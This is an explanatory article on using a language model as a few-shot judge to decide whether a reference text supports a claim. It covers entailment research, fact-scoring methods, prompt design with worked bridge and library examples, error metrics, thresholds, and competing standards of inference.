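# Using a language model to check whether a claim follows from a reference text

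## What is the verify-claim check, and what is it for?

The verify-claim check uses a large language model to check whether a reference text supports a claim. Given the text and one claim, the model labels the claim true if the text states it or a reader could deduce it from the text, and false otherwise. Several research groups have built similar checks under other names, mostly to measure how much of a language model's writing is supported by a source.

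Suppose a notice on a library door reads, "Open Monday to Saturday, 9 am to 6 pm. Closed on Sundays." The claim that the library is closed at 7 pm on a Tuesday should be judged true, because anyone can work it out from the notice, even though the notice doesn't state it. Now suppose the claim is that the library lends films. It may well do so, but the notice gives no reason to think so, and the right verdict is false.

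A *claim* is one sentence that a reader can understand without the surrounding text. The *reference* is the text the model checks the claim against, and the check takes it as given even if it is wrong. The *judge* is the language model that returns the verdict. Its prompt is a *few-shot prompt*, which means it includes several solved cases before the one to be judged. A claim is *supported* if the reference states it or a reader can deduce it from the reference. Researchers also use the terms "attributable", "entailed" and "grounded", with somewhat different criteria.

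"Unsupported" is a safer label than "false" for the claims that a judge rejects, because most of them are not known to be false. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, asked annotators to compare 320 claims from machine-written answers with the results of a Google search. The results supported 176 of the claims and contradicted 9. For another 128, the results lacked information on at least part of the claim, and for the last 7 they conflicted with each other. A judge with only two labels should therefore reject 144 of these claims, though only 9 of them had clear evidence against them.

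### Support, truth and reliability

The verify-claim check tests only whether the reference supports a claim, not whether the claim is true or the reference is trustworthy. People easily confuse these three questions.

A claim can be true even if the reference text does not support it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) searched the rest of the web for 30 statements that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. One was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which appears in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. A judge with Wikipedia as its reference would be right to reject that claim.

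A false claim can also pass the check if the reference is wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia passage saying that Sajid Nadiadwala had won various debut director awards for the film *Kick* (2014), while a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one. A judge that saw only the passage should accept the claim about various awards, since the passage states it. A more skilled judge wouldn't fix this, because the error is in the reference. Min and colleagues accept this consequence. They think the truth of a statement should depend on a source that users consider trustworthy, so somebody has to choose that source before checking starts.

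To get from the library notice to the claim about Tuesday evening, a reader has to know that Tuesday falls between Monday and Saturday. A fact like this, which the reader supplies because it is missing from the reference, is called *bridging knowledge*. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, allow background knowledge to help the text establish a claim, but not to establish the claim alone. The library notice does not support "Paris is the capital of France", because that claim is true whatever the notice contains.

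Checking whether a claim follows from a text is different from asking a model whether the claim is true. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers had given to more than 6,000 political claims. A model can do badly on that task because it lacks the facts. A verify-claim check includes the relevant text in the prompt, so results from one task transfer poorly to the other.

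### The two errors and how to count them

A judge makes a *false negative* error when it rejects a claim that the reference supports, and a *false positive* error when it accepts a claim that the reference does not support.

| | Judge accepts the claim | Judge rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference supports the claim** | Correct (true positive) | False negative |
| **Reference does not support the claim** | False positive | Correct (true negative) |

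*Sensitivity* is the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A judge can score high on one and low on the other. Suppose a reference supports 80 out of 100 claims, and the judge accepts 76 of those 80 but also 10 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 50%. It does no better than a coin flip on the unsupported claims, even though its overall accuracy is a respectable 86%.

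Many researchers report F1 instead. For any one class of claims, *precision* is the share of the judge's labels for that class that are right, and *recall* is the share of claims in that class that the judge labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the example, the supported class has a precision of 76/86 and a recall of 76/80, so its F1 is 0.92. The unsupported class has a precision of 10/14 and a recall of 10/20, so its F1 is 0.59. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the two, here 0.75. It weights both classes equally, so a judge that accepted all 100 claims would have a macro F1 of only 0.44, even though it would be right 80% of the time.

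"False positive" and "false negative" can swap meanings from one paper to another. Papers on hallucination, where a language model makes things up, often treat the hallucination as the thing to detect, and so as the positive class. A "false negative" in such a paper is an invented claim that the judge accepted, which is a false positive in the table above. Min and colleagues' F1 score follows this convention. It measures how well a judge finds facts that are *not* supported, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero, while a judge that rejects everything scores 71.4 out of 100 on biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Anyone comparing error rates across papers first has to find out which class each paper treats as positive.

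### From textual entailment to VERISCORE

Researchers were having machines judge whether one text follows from another well before large language models existed. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) documents a contest that Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised for PASCAL, a European research network. Each item paired a short text with a "hypothesis". The text entailed the hypothesis if people who read the text would typically infer that the hypothesis was true. For instance, a reader may infer from "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" that Peugeot manufactures cars.

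The 800 test pairs were half positive and half negative, so guessing would score 50%. The competing systems scored between 50% and 60%. Two human annotators agreed on only about 80% of the original pairs. The organisers removed the pairs they disagreed on, then about another 13% that looked controversial. With these hard cases removed, outside groups who later labelled parts of the remaining set matched the official answers 91% to 96% of the time.

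Later rounds moved closer to practical work. By the seventh, Bentivogli and colleagues were giving systems a hypothesis and up to 100 sentences from real news articles, and asking which sentences entailed the hypothesis. Only 1,308 of the 22,426 judgments in the test set were positive, and the best system reached an F1 of 48 out of 100. From the mid-2010s, researchers also built much larger collections of sentence pairs under the name *natural language inference*. These were big enough to train neural networks, and commonly labeled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral.

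Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, applied textual entailment to fact-checking. FEVER contains 185,445 claims, according to *CFEVER* (2024), which introduced a Chinese dataset for the same kind of task. Annotators wrote the claims by altering sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, and in a further round labelled each one "Supports", "Refutes" or "Not Enough Information". According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), researchers have mostly split the task into three steps: finding the right document, finding the right sentences in it, and judging the claim against them. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes the need to search a large body of text for evidence as a key difference from textual entailment. This search also made the task hard, and the best system built by Thorne, Vlachos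 and colleagues reached 31.87% accuracy. The verify-claim check does only the last step, judging a claim against text that someone has already found.

FEVER's claims were single sentences written by people, but chatbots produce whole paragraphs, which can mix correct and incorrect statements. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method, FActScore, therefore splits a text into short statements of one fact each, a step known as *decomposition*, and checks each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the proportion of facts that are supported. The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source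 version, makes the same three assumptions.

To measure how often people agree on such verdicts, Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their machine-written biographies to two annotators each. The pairs agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. These figures are high, but biographies are a favourable case. Min and colleagues chose them because they consist of specific, checkable statements. Even so, about 70% of the disagreements came from facts whose support was open to debate, which is some evidence against the first assumption.

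SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced the fixed Wikipedia page with Google Search. It rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, drops facts that seem irrelevant to the question, runs several searches, and then has a language model give the verdict. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with free use of the internet labelled each fact. SAFE matched the majority label 84.48% of the time, compared with 69.97% for FActScore.

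That gap arises partly because Zhao and colleagues' annotators were in effect judging whether claims were true, while FActScore was checking whether a single page supported them. For example, one biography of Lanny Flaherty said that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page includes this fact, but Flaherty's does not, and FActScore rejected the claim. Zhao and colleagues count the rejection as an error, which it is if the question is whether the biography is accurate, but it is correct if the question is whether Flaherty's page supports the claim.

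VERISCORE (Song and colleagues, 2024) extracts only claims that a reader could verify, whereas FActScore and SAFE break up everything in an answer, including material that nobody could check. For example, when a chatbot explained the colour of beetroot to a child, SAFE's method extracted the claim that the pigment betacyanin is like a superhero cape. VERISCORE searches for each claim, then passes the claim and the search results to a judge with a few-shot prompt. Of these systems, it is the closest to the verify-claim check. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned a small open model on verdicts from GPT-4o to do the judging more cheaply, an example of a *trained verifier*.

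Song and colleagues had three annotators label the same 50 claims, and all three agreed on 82% of them. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. Agreement was lower than in FActScore, but three people had to agree instead of two, they had an extra label for contradiction, and the claims came from many kinds of answer, including history and popular science. SAFE's 84.48% measures agreement between a machine and people, rather than among people.

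### What people use it for

Much of the interest in automatic judges comes from their being cheaper than human checkers. Min and colleagues paid $4 to have people check one short biography, and at that rate the 6,500 biographies they later scored by machine would have cost $26,000. A cheap judge also lets researchers run experiments that would otherwise be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, changing nothing else, and found that the share of supported facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

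In citation checking, the reference is the page that a sentence cites. A citation alone is a poor guide to whether the sentence is supported. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a person or a model has to compare the sentence with a source. In tests of summaries, the reference is the original document and the claims are the sentences of the summary.

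The answer under test can also serve as the reference text, with the claims taken from a good answer. *FaaF* (Katranidis and Barany, 2024) uses this setup to measure how complete an answer is when a model writes it with the help of retrieved documents. The study drew 281 facts from good answers to a set of questions and checked whether weaker answers to the same questions contained them. Human annotators found 30.6% of the facts in answers that a model had written without any source, and 8.5% in answers that were deliberately incomplete.

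Two further uses depend more on each verdict being correct. Developers can reward a model during training for claims that a judge accepts. Researchers who study a model's internals can use a judge to check statements about them against a written record of what they already know about the model.

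## How does a few-shot judge reach its verdict, step by step?

A language model writes by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from all the text before it. A few-shot prompt presents solved cases, followed by an unfinished one that stops where the answer should go. The most likely continuation is a verdict in the same form and, if the examples are good, by the same standard. The examples do not change the model's weights, so they have no effect on later calls that leave them out.

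The procedure has seven steps:

1. Prepare the claim and the reference. The claim has to make sense alone, so "It reopened in 1970" becomes "The Harrow Bridge reopened in 1970". The reference has to include the relevant passage.
2. State the rule: what counts as support, and what to answer in doubtful cases.
3. Show the solved examples.
4. Present the new reference and claim in the same layout as the examples.
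5. Let the model write a reason and a verdict, or a verdict alone.
6. Parse the output, which means having a program turn the model's text into a label. If it finds no label, ask again.
7. If wanted, repeat steps 4 to 6 and take a majority vote, one of several ways to reduce errors.

### A complete prompt

The prompt below follows these steps for an invented bridge.

```
You will see a reference and one claim. Answer "true" if the
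reference states the claim or if a reader can deduce the claim
from it. Otherwise answer "false". Treat the reference as correct.
Write a one-sentence reason, then the verdict.
```

Reference: The shop sells tea and coffee. It opens at 8 am and
closes nine hours later.
Claim: The shop closes at 5 pm.
Reason: Nine hours after 8 am is 5 pm.
Verdict: true

Reference: The shop sells tea and coffee. It opens at 8 am and
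closes nine hours later.
Claim: The shop sells cakes.
Reason: The reference does not mention cakes.
Verdict: false

Reference: Ana Price left the match early, a minute after a hard
tackle. She missed the next two games.
Claim: Ana Price did not play the whole match.
Reason: She left early.
Verdict: true

Reference: Ana Price left the match early, a minute after a hard
tackle. She missed the next two games.
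Claim: The tackle injured Ana Price.
Reason: The reference gives the order of events but not the cause.
Verdict: false

Reference: The Harrow Bridge opened in May 1931. It was closed for
repairs in March 1968, a week after the flood, and reopened two
years later.
Claim: The flood damaged the Harrow Bridge.
Reason:
```

The text stops after "Reason:", so the model's next words should be a reason, followed by a verdict. To check another claim about the bridge, a program replaces the last claim and sends the whole prompt again. These are the verdicts that the prompt aims for on five claims:

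| Claim about the Harrow Bridge | Relation to the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931. | Stated | True |
| It reopened in 1970. | Deducible: 1968 plus two years | True |
| The flood damaged it. | Reasonable but unstated | False |
| The flood destroyed it. | Close wording, stronger meaning | False |
| It carries road traffic. | Not addressed | False |

Checking the reopening claim takes a little arithmetic. "Two years later" could mean two years after the flood or two years after the closure, but both readings give 1970. The damage claim is the hardest to judge. Most people who read that a bridge closed for repairs a week after a flood would assume that the flood had damaged it, but the repairs might have been for rust and planned long before. The claim that the flood destroyed the bridge shares nearly all its words with the damage claim, but it fits badly with a bridge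 that workers repaired and reopened. The road traffic claim is uncertain because the Harrow Bridge could be a railway bridge or a footbridge.

### What examples add to the rule

The rule in the prompt depends on the word "deduce", and people can reasonably disagree about what that covers. Researchers use different rules. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) accepts information that is stated or can be "necessarily inferred" from the text. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that accepts what can be "logically deduced". SAFE's prompt checks whether the text "strongly implied" the statement, and the one in *RankJudge* (2026) also counts "reasonable inferences". The damage claim should fail under the first two rules and pass under the last. Under SAFE's rule it could go either way.

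Judges can differ greatly even when given the same prompt. To measure how much information survives when a model removes sensitive details from a text, Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mask such details in 514 emails and essays. Five models then judged which of the harmless facts a reader could still infer. All five received the same masked texts, facts and prompt, and the prompt contained no solved examples. GPT-5 judged 36.8% of the facts still inferable, while GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, judged 86.4% inferable. More capable judges were generally stricter.

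It is hard to say which judge was right because the list of facts included some loose inferences. Jeon and colleagues allowed facts such as "the speaker is affiliated with that company" when the text mentioned only that the speaker attended a meeting there. A judge that takes "necessarily" literally should reject such a fact, even when it is given the original text. A solved example could have shown the judges whether these inferences count.

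*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt with examples to check statements about patients against their medical records. In one example, the claim is that Mr. Sanchez has severe cardiac disease, and the reference gives only an ejection fraction of 23%. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and it is above 50% in a healthy person. The verdict is "Supported". The written rule doesn't mention medical knowledge, but the example shows that the judge may use it to connect the reference to the claim.

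Examples can also show the judge what to do when the reference doesn't address a claim. In another of Chung and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the reference lists allergies to latex and to cefazolin, a different antibiotic. The verdict is "Not Addressed". Chen and colleagues include a similar case in the prompt they use to label claims. The reference describes Michael Scott, a character in the sitcom *The Office*, as the regional manager of the paper company Dunder Mifflin, and the claim is that he founded the Michael Scott Paper Company. He does found it in the series, but the example's verdict is false because the reference doesn't mention it. A judge told only to use the reference could easily miss this distinction between a claim that is true and one that the reference supports.

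Chen and colleagues add the instruction "If it is ambiguous, answer False", which suits a verify-claim check. Some other prompts handle a reference that is silent on the claim badly, or in a way that suits a different task. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) asks whether an answer is correct and tells the judge to "use your best judgment" if the search results are inconclusive. The judge might then accept that the Harrow Bridge carries road traffic because most bridges do. The judges in *JuryProbe* (2026) decide whether a claim is "fully consistent with the reference". Taken literally, that also allows the road traffic claim, because nothing in the reference conflicts with it.

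Finally, examples show the output format. A model that has just read four verdicts in lower case, each after the word "Verdict", is likely to write the fifth the same way. A written description can also specify the format, and many prompts include both.

### Moving the line with one example

Suppose that the last solved example in the prompt above changed to this:

```
Claim: The tackle injured Ana Price.
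Reason: An injury is the obvious explanation for leaving a minute
after a hard tackle and missing two games.
Verdict: true
```

The wording of the rule at the top hasn't changed, but the example extends "deduce" to cover the obvious explanation of a sequence of events. A judge that follows the example should therefore accept that the flood damaged the Harrow Bridge. Its verdicts on the other four claims should stay the same. The claim that the flood destroyed the bridge is worth checking, because a judge that has learned to accept unstated causes might also accept overstated damage. An extra example could guard against this, such as one that marks "The tackle ended Ana Price's career" as false.

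How far real judges follow such a change is less certain. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 159 claims whose support was debatable and gave them to judges with two prompts. GPT-4o accepted 90.6% of the claims that depended on knowledge missing from the document when it was given SAFE's prompt, which has no solved examples, but 65.6% when it was given a few-shot prompt. For claims where the document was incomplete or indirect, the figure fell from 83.3% to 66.7%. Most other models also became stricter with the few-shot prompt.

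The judges could have become stricter because of the examples or because the written rule also changed. Under SAFE's rule, a judge accepts whatever the document strongly implies, while Seo and colleagues' few-shot prompt tells the judge to reject a statement if any of its information is missing from the document. Separating the two effects would require keeping the rule fixed and changing only the verdicts in the examples, as in the Ana Price case.

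### Choosing, balancing and ordering the examples

A good set of examples covers the cases a judge is likely to get wrong, such as a deduction, a claim the reference doesn't address, a claim that goes slightly too far, and a borderline inference. Claims copied from the reference are easy, so they teach little. Chen and colleagues' four examples come close to this mix: the claim about the paper company, one that changes Michael Scott's job from regional manager to chief executive, a plain restatement, and a comparison the judge has to draw from the phrase "like his counterpart". All four use the same reference, so the judge can't get them right by linking a topic with a verdict. For the same reason, the prompt above uses each of its two references twice, once with a true verdict and once with a false one.

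The reasons in the examples need checking too, because the model may imitate them. One of Chung and colleagues' examples rejects the claim that a patient has poorly controlled diabetes, on the grounds that her blood sugar reading of 6.8% is in the normal range. The verdict is defensible, since doctors often aim to keep diabetic patients below 7%, but the reason is wrong because the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5%.

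The particular examples seem to matter little if the method for choosing them is sound. Seo and colleagues drew nine at random from two collections of entailment problems, three for each of three labels. They had language models write the reasoning for each example and then corrected it. To check whether their results depended on the draw, they made four more sets in the same way and tested all five on four models. Macro F1 varied most for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, ranging from 73.4 to 75.1. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 86.4 to 87.4. Using examples rather than none, which a later section covers, improved scores by more than these differences.

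This makes it less likely that the score came from a lucky set of examples, but it doesn't show that the choice of examples is unimportant. All five sets came from the same sources, so they probably allowed about the same amount of inference. Macro F1 can also stay about the same when a judge makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, for instance by accepting more borderline claims and also more unsupported ones.

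A model that continues patterns may favour whichever verdict appears most often in the prompt, so the balance of labels matters. The altered Ana Price example leaves the prompt with three true verdicts and one false. If the judge then accepts more claims, the cause could be either the content of the example or the imbalance. A fair test would change one of the other true examples to a false one. Balance also depends on how the labels are grouped. Seo and colleagues' nine examples are split evenly over three labels, but two of those labels mean "unsupported", so only a third of the examples are positive.

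The order of the examples may also affect the verdict, because the last one is closest to the new case and might have more influence. Chen and colleagues put two true cases before two false ones, while the prompt above alternates them. None of the experiments described here varied order alone, so they give no reason to prefer either arrangement. Seo and colleagues changed whole sets of examples at once, and Chung and colleagues used one fixed set of prompts. Developers can easily test their own prompt by reversing the order of the examples, rerunning it on a few hundred claims, and counting how many verdicts change.

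### From the model's words to a verdict

If a judge writes its reason before its verdict, the reason can influence the verdict, because each new token depends on the text so far. A reason written afterward can only justify the verdict. Seo and colleagues' few-shot prompt puts the reasoning first, while Chung and colleagues and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* put the verdict first. The order matters less for models that reason at length before they write any visible answer.

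Written reasoning doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. Seo and colleagues trained a small verifier whose macro F1 was 83.8 both with and without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues compared prompts, step-by-step reasoning helped some models and not others. But people can read the reasoning to see where a judge went wrong.

Next, a program has to find the verdict in the output. A program that only looks for the word "true" would misread "The claim is not true". *JuryProbe* avoids most such errors by asking for a single word and accepting only a strict match. Anything else counts as a parse failure. For the final results, the program sent the same prompt again after each failure until every case had a verdict.

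Other prompts ask for JSON, a standard format with named fields that programs can read. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025) uses a French prompt that asks for only JSON. It labels a sentence 1 if all its information can be deduced from the sources and 0 if any of it can't. Chung and colleagues used software that forces the model's output into the right JSON structure, but their model still sometimes repeated nonsense. When that happened, they raised the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, in steps of 0.1 until they got a valid answer.

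The judge may still fail on some claims after several attempts, and how people count these failures affects the score. If they count them as "false", every supported claim among them becomes a false negative. If they drop them, the score covers only the claims the judge could handle, which may be the easier ones.

### Probabilities and thresholds

A verdict of "true" doesn't show how close the decision was. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write, and some providers let users see these numbers. Suppose that at the point where the verdict should go, "true" has a probability of 0.54 and "false" has 0.36. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens. The judge's score for the claim is then

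p = P(true) ÷ (P(true) + P(false)) = 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.60.

Spellings such as "True" and "TRUE" have their own tokens, so the program should first add their probabilities to the total for the matching verdict. This method works best when the model gives only a verdict. If the model has just written "The reference does not mention cakes", "false" is almost certain to come next, and p shows little about how doubtful the case was before it wrote that sentence. Chen and colleagues instead ask the judge to write a score between 0 and 1.

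Given a score, a developer can choose a *threshold* and accept only the claims above it. Here are some invented scores for the Harrow Bridge claims, with the verdicts at three thresholds:

| Claim | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931. | 0.99 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| It reopened in 1970. | 0.90 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| The flood damaged it. | 0.60 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
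| It carries road traffic. | 0.15 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The flood destroyed it. | 0.05 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Raising the threshold can only remove claims from the accepted group, so false positives can't increase and false negatives can't decrease. On the strict reading of "deduce", a threshold of 0.5 produces one false positive (the damage claim), 0.8 produces no errors, and 0.95 produces one false negative (the reopening claim). On the generous reading, the damage claim is supported, so a threshold of 0.8 wrongly rejects it. Choosing the best threshold therefore requires first deciding how much inference to allow.

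The best threshold also depends on how bad each error is. Let A be the harm from a false positive and B the harm from a false negative. If p is the true probability that the claim is supported, accepting the claim has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting it has an expected harm of p × B. Accepting is better when p is greater than A ÷ (A + B). If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, the threshold should be 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If they are equally bad, it should be 0.5.

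This calculation assumes that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are supported. A model's scores may not be calibrated, so it is safer to choose the threshold by testing on labelled claims. Chen and colleagues study a formal version of this called *conformal filtering*, which removes doubtful claims from a model's answers. For each of n labelled answers, they find the lowest threshold that would remove all its unsupported claims. They sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and, for an acceptable failure rate α, choose the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 answers and a failure rate of 10%, this is the 90th smallest. If new answers resemble the labelled ones, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in a new answer is supported.

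When Chen and colleagues required high reliability, the filter often left answers that were empty or too vague to be useful. The guarantee failed when the new data differed from the labelled data, or when the researchers added plausible false claims. It also depends on the labels being accurate. Theirs came from GPT-5-nano, which agreed with two student annotators on 76.5% and 77.0% of labels. The students agreed with each other on only 73.0%, so it is unclear how much better any labels could have been.

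### Two labels or three

The verify-claim check has two labels, but many similar checks have three: supported, contradicted and not addressed. For example, the reference contradicts the claim that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932, but has no information to confirm or contradict a claim about the bridge's road traffic. With two labels, both claims are labelled false. An editor would want to correct the date, but would look for another source on the traffic.

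The number of labels can change what readers conclude from a study. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the articles' claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and had too little information on 30.5%. With only two labels, almost 32% of the claims would have counted as unsupported, and readers could not have seen how rarely Wikipedia contradicted the model.

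Some calculations also need the third label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compare a checklist of known facts with a model's answer and label each fact Consistent, Contradictory or Missing. Recall is the share of all facts labelled Consistent. Precision leaves out the missing facts, so it is consistent ÷ (consistent + contradictory). Suppose one answer gets six of ten facts right and omits the other four, while another gets six right and contradicts four. Both have a recall of 0.6, but the first has a precision of 1 and the second 0.6, a difference that would be lost if missing and contradictory facts shared a label.

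The line between contradicted and not addressed is often hard to draw. Given the claim that the flood destroyed the Harrow Bridge, one person might say that the repairs contradict it, and another that the reference never describes the damage. Chung and colleagues avoid this particular problem by defining "Not Supported" more broadly, to include claims with only partial support, but their clinicians still disagreed. On single claims from machine-written summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. They agreed 34.0% of the time when at least one had chosen "Not Supported", and 31.1% when at least one had chosen "Not Addressed". Part of this drop comes from how the groups are formed, since one dissenting vote is enough to include a claim.

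Judges also have trouble distinguishing claims the reference contradicts from claims it doesn't address. When a person reviewed 99 of the verdicts in *LLMpedia*, 33 for each label, the number of contradicted claims fell from 33 to 24. Chung and colleagues' judge often chose "Not Supported" where the clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". Merging the two labels raised its agreement with the clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points on summaries written by people, to about 79%. Much of the judge's apparent error therefore came from confusing two kinds of unsupported claim.

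Seo and colleagues combine the two approaches by having their judges choose among three labels and merging the two negative ones only when calculating scores. This preserves the distinction between the negative labels, whereas a developer who asks for two labels and later wants three has to run the judge again.

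## When does a claim count as following from a text?

Whether a judge should accept the claim that the flood damaged the Harrow Bridge depends on how much support the text must give it. Studies use standards ranging from strict proof to partial support, so a verdict that is correct in one study can be wrong in another.

### Five standards

Under the strictest standard, *logical consequence*, a claim follows from a text if it is true in every possible situation in which the text is true. The damage claim does not meet this standard, because the repairs could have had another cause. Even the claim that the bridge reopened in 1970 is in some doubt, because a writer might use "two years later" for a gap of 21 months, and 21 months after March 1968 is December 1969. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), note that the logical definition relies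 on words having fixed meanings in every context, which makes it hard to apply to ordinary writing.

Logical consequence also counts some useless claims as following from a text. "The Harrow Bridge either carries road traffic or does not" follows from any text. In classical logic, every claim follows from a text that contradicts itself, so a reference that gives two different opening dates for the bridge would support the claim that it is made of glass.

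Computers have had little success in proving that one piece of ordinary text follows from another. *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009) describes an attempt by Johan Bos and Katja Markert to do this for the test pairs from the first textual entailment contest. Their system found a formal proof for fewer than 4% of the pairs, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. People had accepted the inference in half of the pairs, and the system failed to prove nearly all of these. One difficulty is translating English into logic, and another is that many proofs need background facts that the text leaves out.

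Hannah Rashkin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a sentence as attributable to a source if a typical listener would agree with the statement "According to this source, [sentence]". "According to the reference, the bridge reopened in 1970" sounds fine, but "According to the reference, the flood damaged the bridge" probably doesn't, because the text never gives that explanation.

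SAFE's looser rule accepts any claim that the source *strongly implies*, but it is unclear whether the damage claim meets that standard. VeriTrail, a Microsoft Research system that traces claims back to their sources, uses the same rule.

The textual entailment contests use a more generous test, which is whether people would typically infer the claim from the text. Readers only have to find the claim most likely true, and they may use common knowledge of language and the world. The damage claim should pass this test. In an example from MacCartney, the text describes several airlines in a poll whose costs grew more than expected, and the claim is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary reader would accept the claim, even though it might be that none of the airlines reported their costs.

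ResearcherBench, a 2025 test of AI research assistants, accepts a claim if the source contains it "entirely or partially". The damage claim would probably pass, since the flood, the bridge and the repairs are all in the reference. So would "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries road traffic", which should fail under every other standard here. This rule loosens how much of the claim needs support, while the other standards differ in how much a reader may infer.

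| Standard | The judge accepts a claim if... | Verdict on the damage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | it is true whenever the reference is true | Reject |
| Attribution | a listener would agree that it is so "according to" the reference | Probably reject |
| Strong implication | the reference strongly implies it | Could go either way |
| Textual entailment | a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true | Accept |
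| Partial support | the reference contains all or part of it | Probably accept |

The order of the middle rows is debatable, because each depends on an imagined reader. The verify-claim check's rule doesn't identify a single row, because the word "deduce" is vague.

### The dispute over the definition

In 2005, the organisers of the first contest admitted that their definition was not yet mature. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued the same year that it needed to be more precise. The three wanted limits on how much world knowledge a reader may use, and they wanted the task to separate kinds of inference that the definition lumped together.

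One kind of inference is entailment proper. For example, if a bridge reopened, it must have closed. Another is *conventional implicature*, which comes from the meaning of a particular word. "Even Tom passed" suggests that people had not expected Tom to pass. A third is *conversational implicature*, which comes from the assumption that writers include things for a reason. If someone writes "Some of the guests left", readers assume that others stayed, because otherwise the writer would have written "all".

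The damage claim is an example of conversational implicature. Readers infer that the writer mentioned the flood because it explains the repairs. Linguists test for such inferences by trying to cancel them. "It was closed for repairs a week after the flood, which had not touched it" is a little odd but consistent, whereas "It reopened two years later, having never closed" is a contradiction. A strict judge could use this test as a rule of thumb and reject any claim that the writer could have denied without contradiction.

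Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied in a 2006 manuscript whose subtitle begins "It's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it" (listed in Manning's *Papers and publications*). According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Manning opposed prescribing which inferences people may make. Manning argued, they say, that the task should feel natural to annotators without special training, and that machines should learn the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. In a talk the same year, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning described the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes.

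The two sides agreed that "inference" was a better name for the task than "entailment", but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find no formal consensus on the rest. They describe a choice between a precise definition that may be impractical and a natural one that may be badly defined, and they observe that the field has drifted toward the natural one. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) describes a system entered in the third contest that translated both texts into a formal representation before comparing them. The team included Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch, and even these advocates of precision ran a looser version of the system alongside the strict one.

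### Strict or lenient?

A strict rule makes verdicts easier to check. If a judge accepts the claim that the bridge reopened in 1970, it can cite the two dates, and anyone can redo the sum. It has no sentence to cite for the damage claim, so anyone checking that verdict has to estimate, without help from the reference, how often bridges close for repairs after a flood that didn't damage them.

The risk of error also grows when guesses are combined. Suppose a judge accepts claims that are 90% likely to be true given the text, and someone builds an argument on five of them. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59%. The danger is greater when accepted claims go into a new document that later serves as a reference. If that document states a guess such as "the flood damaged the bridge" as fact, even a strict judge will accept it.

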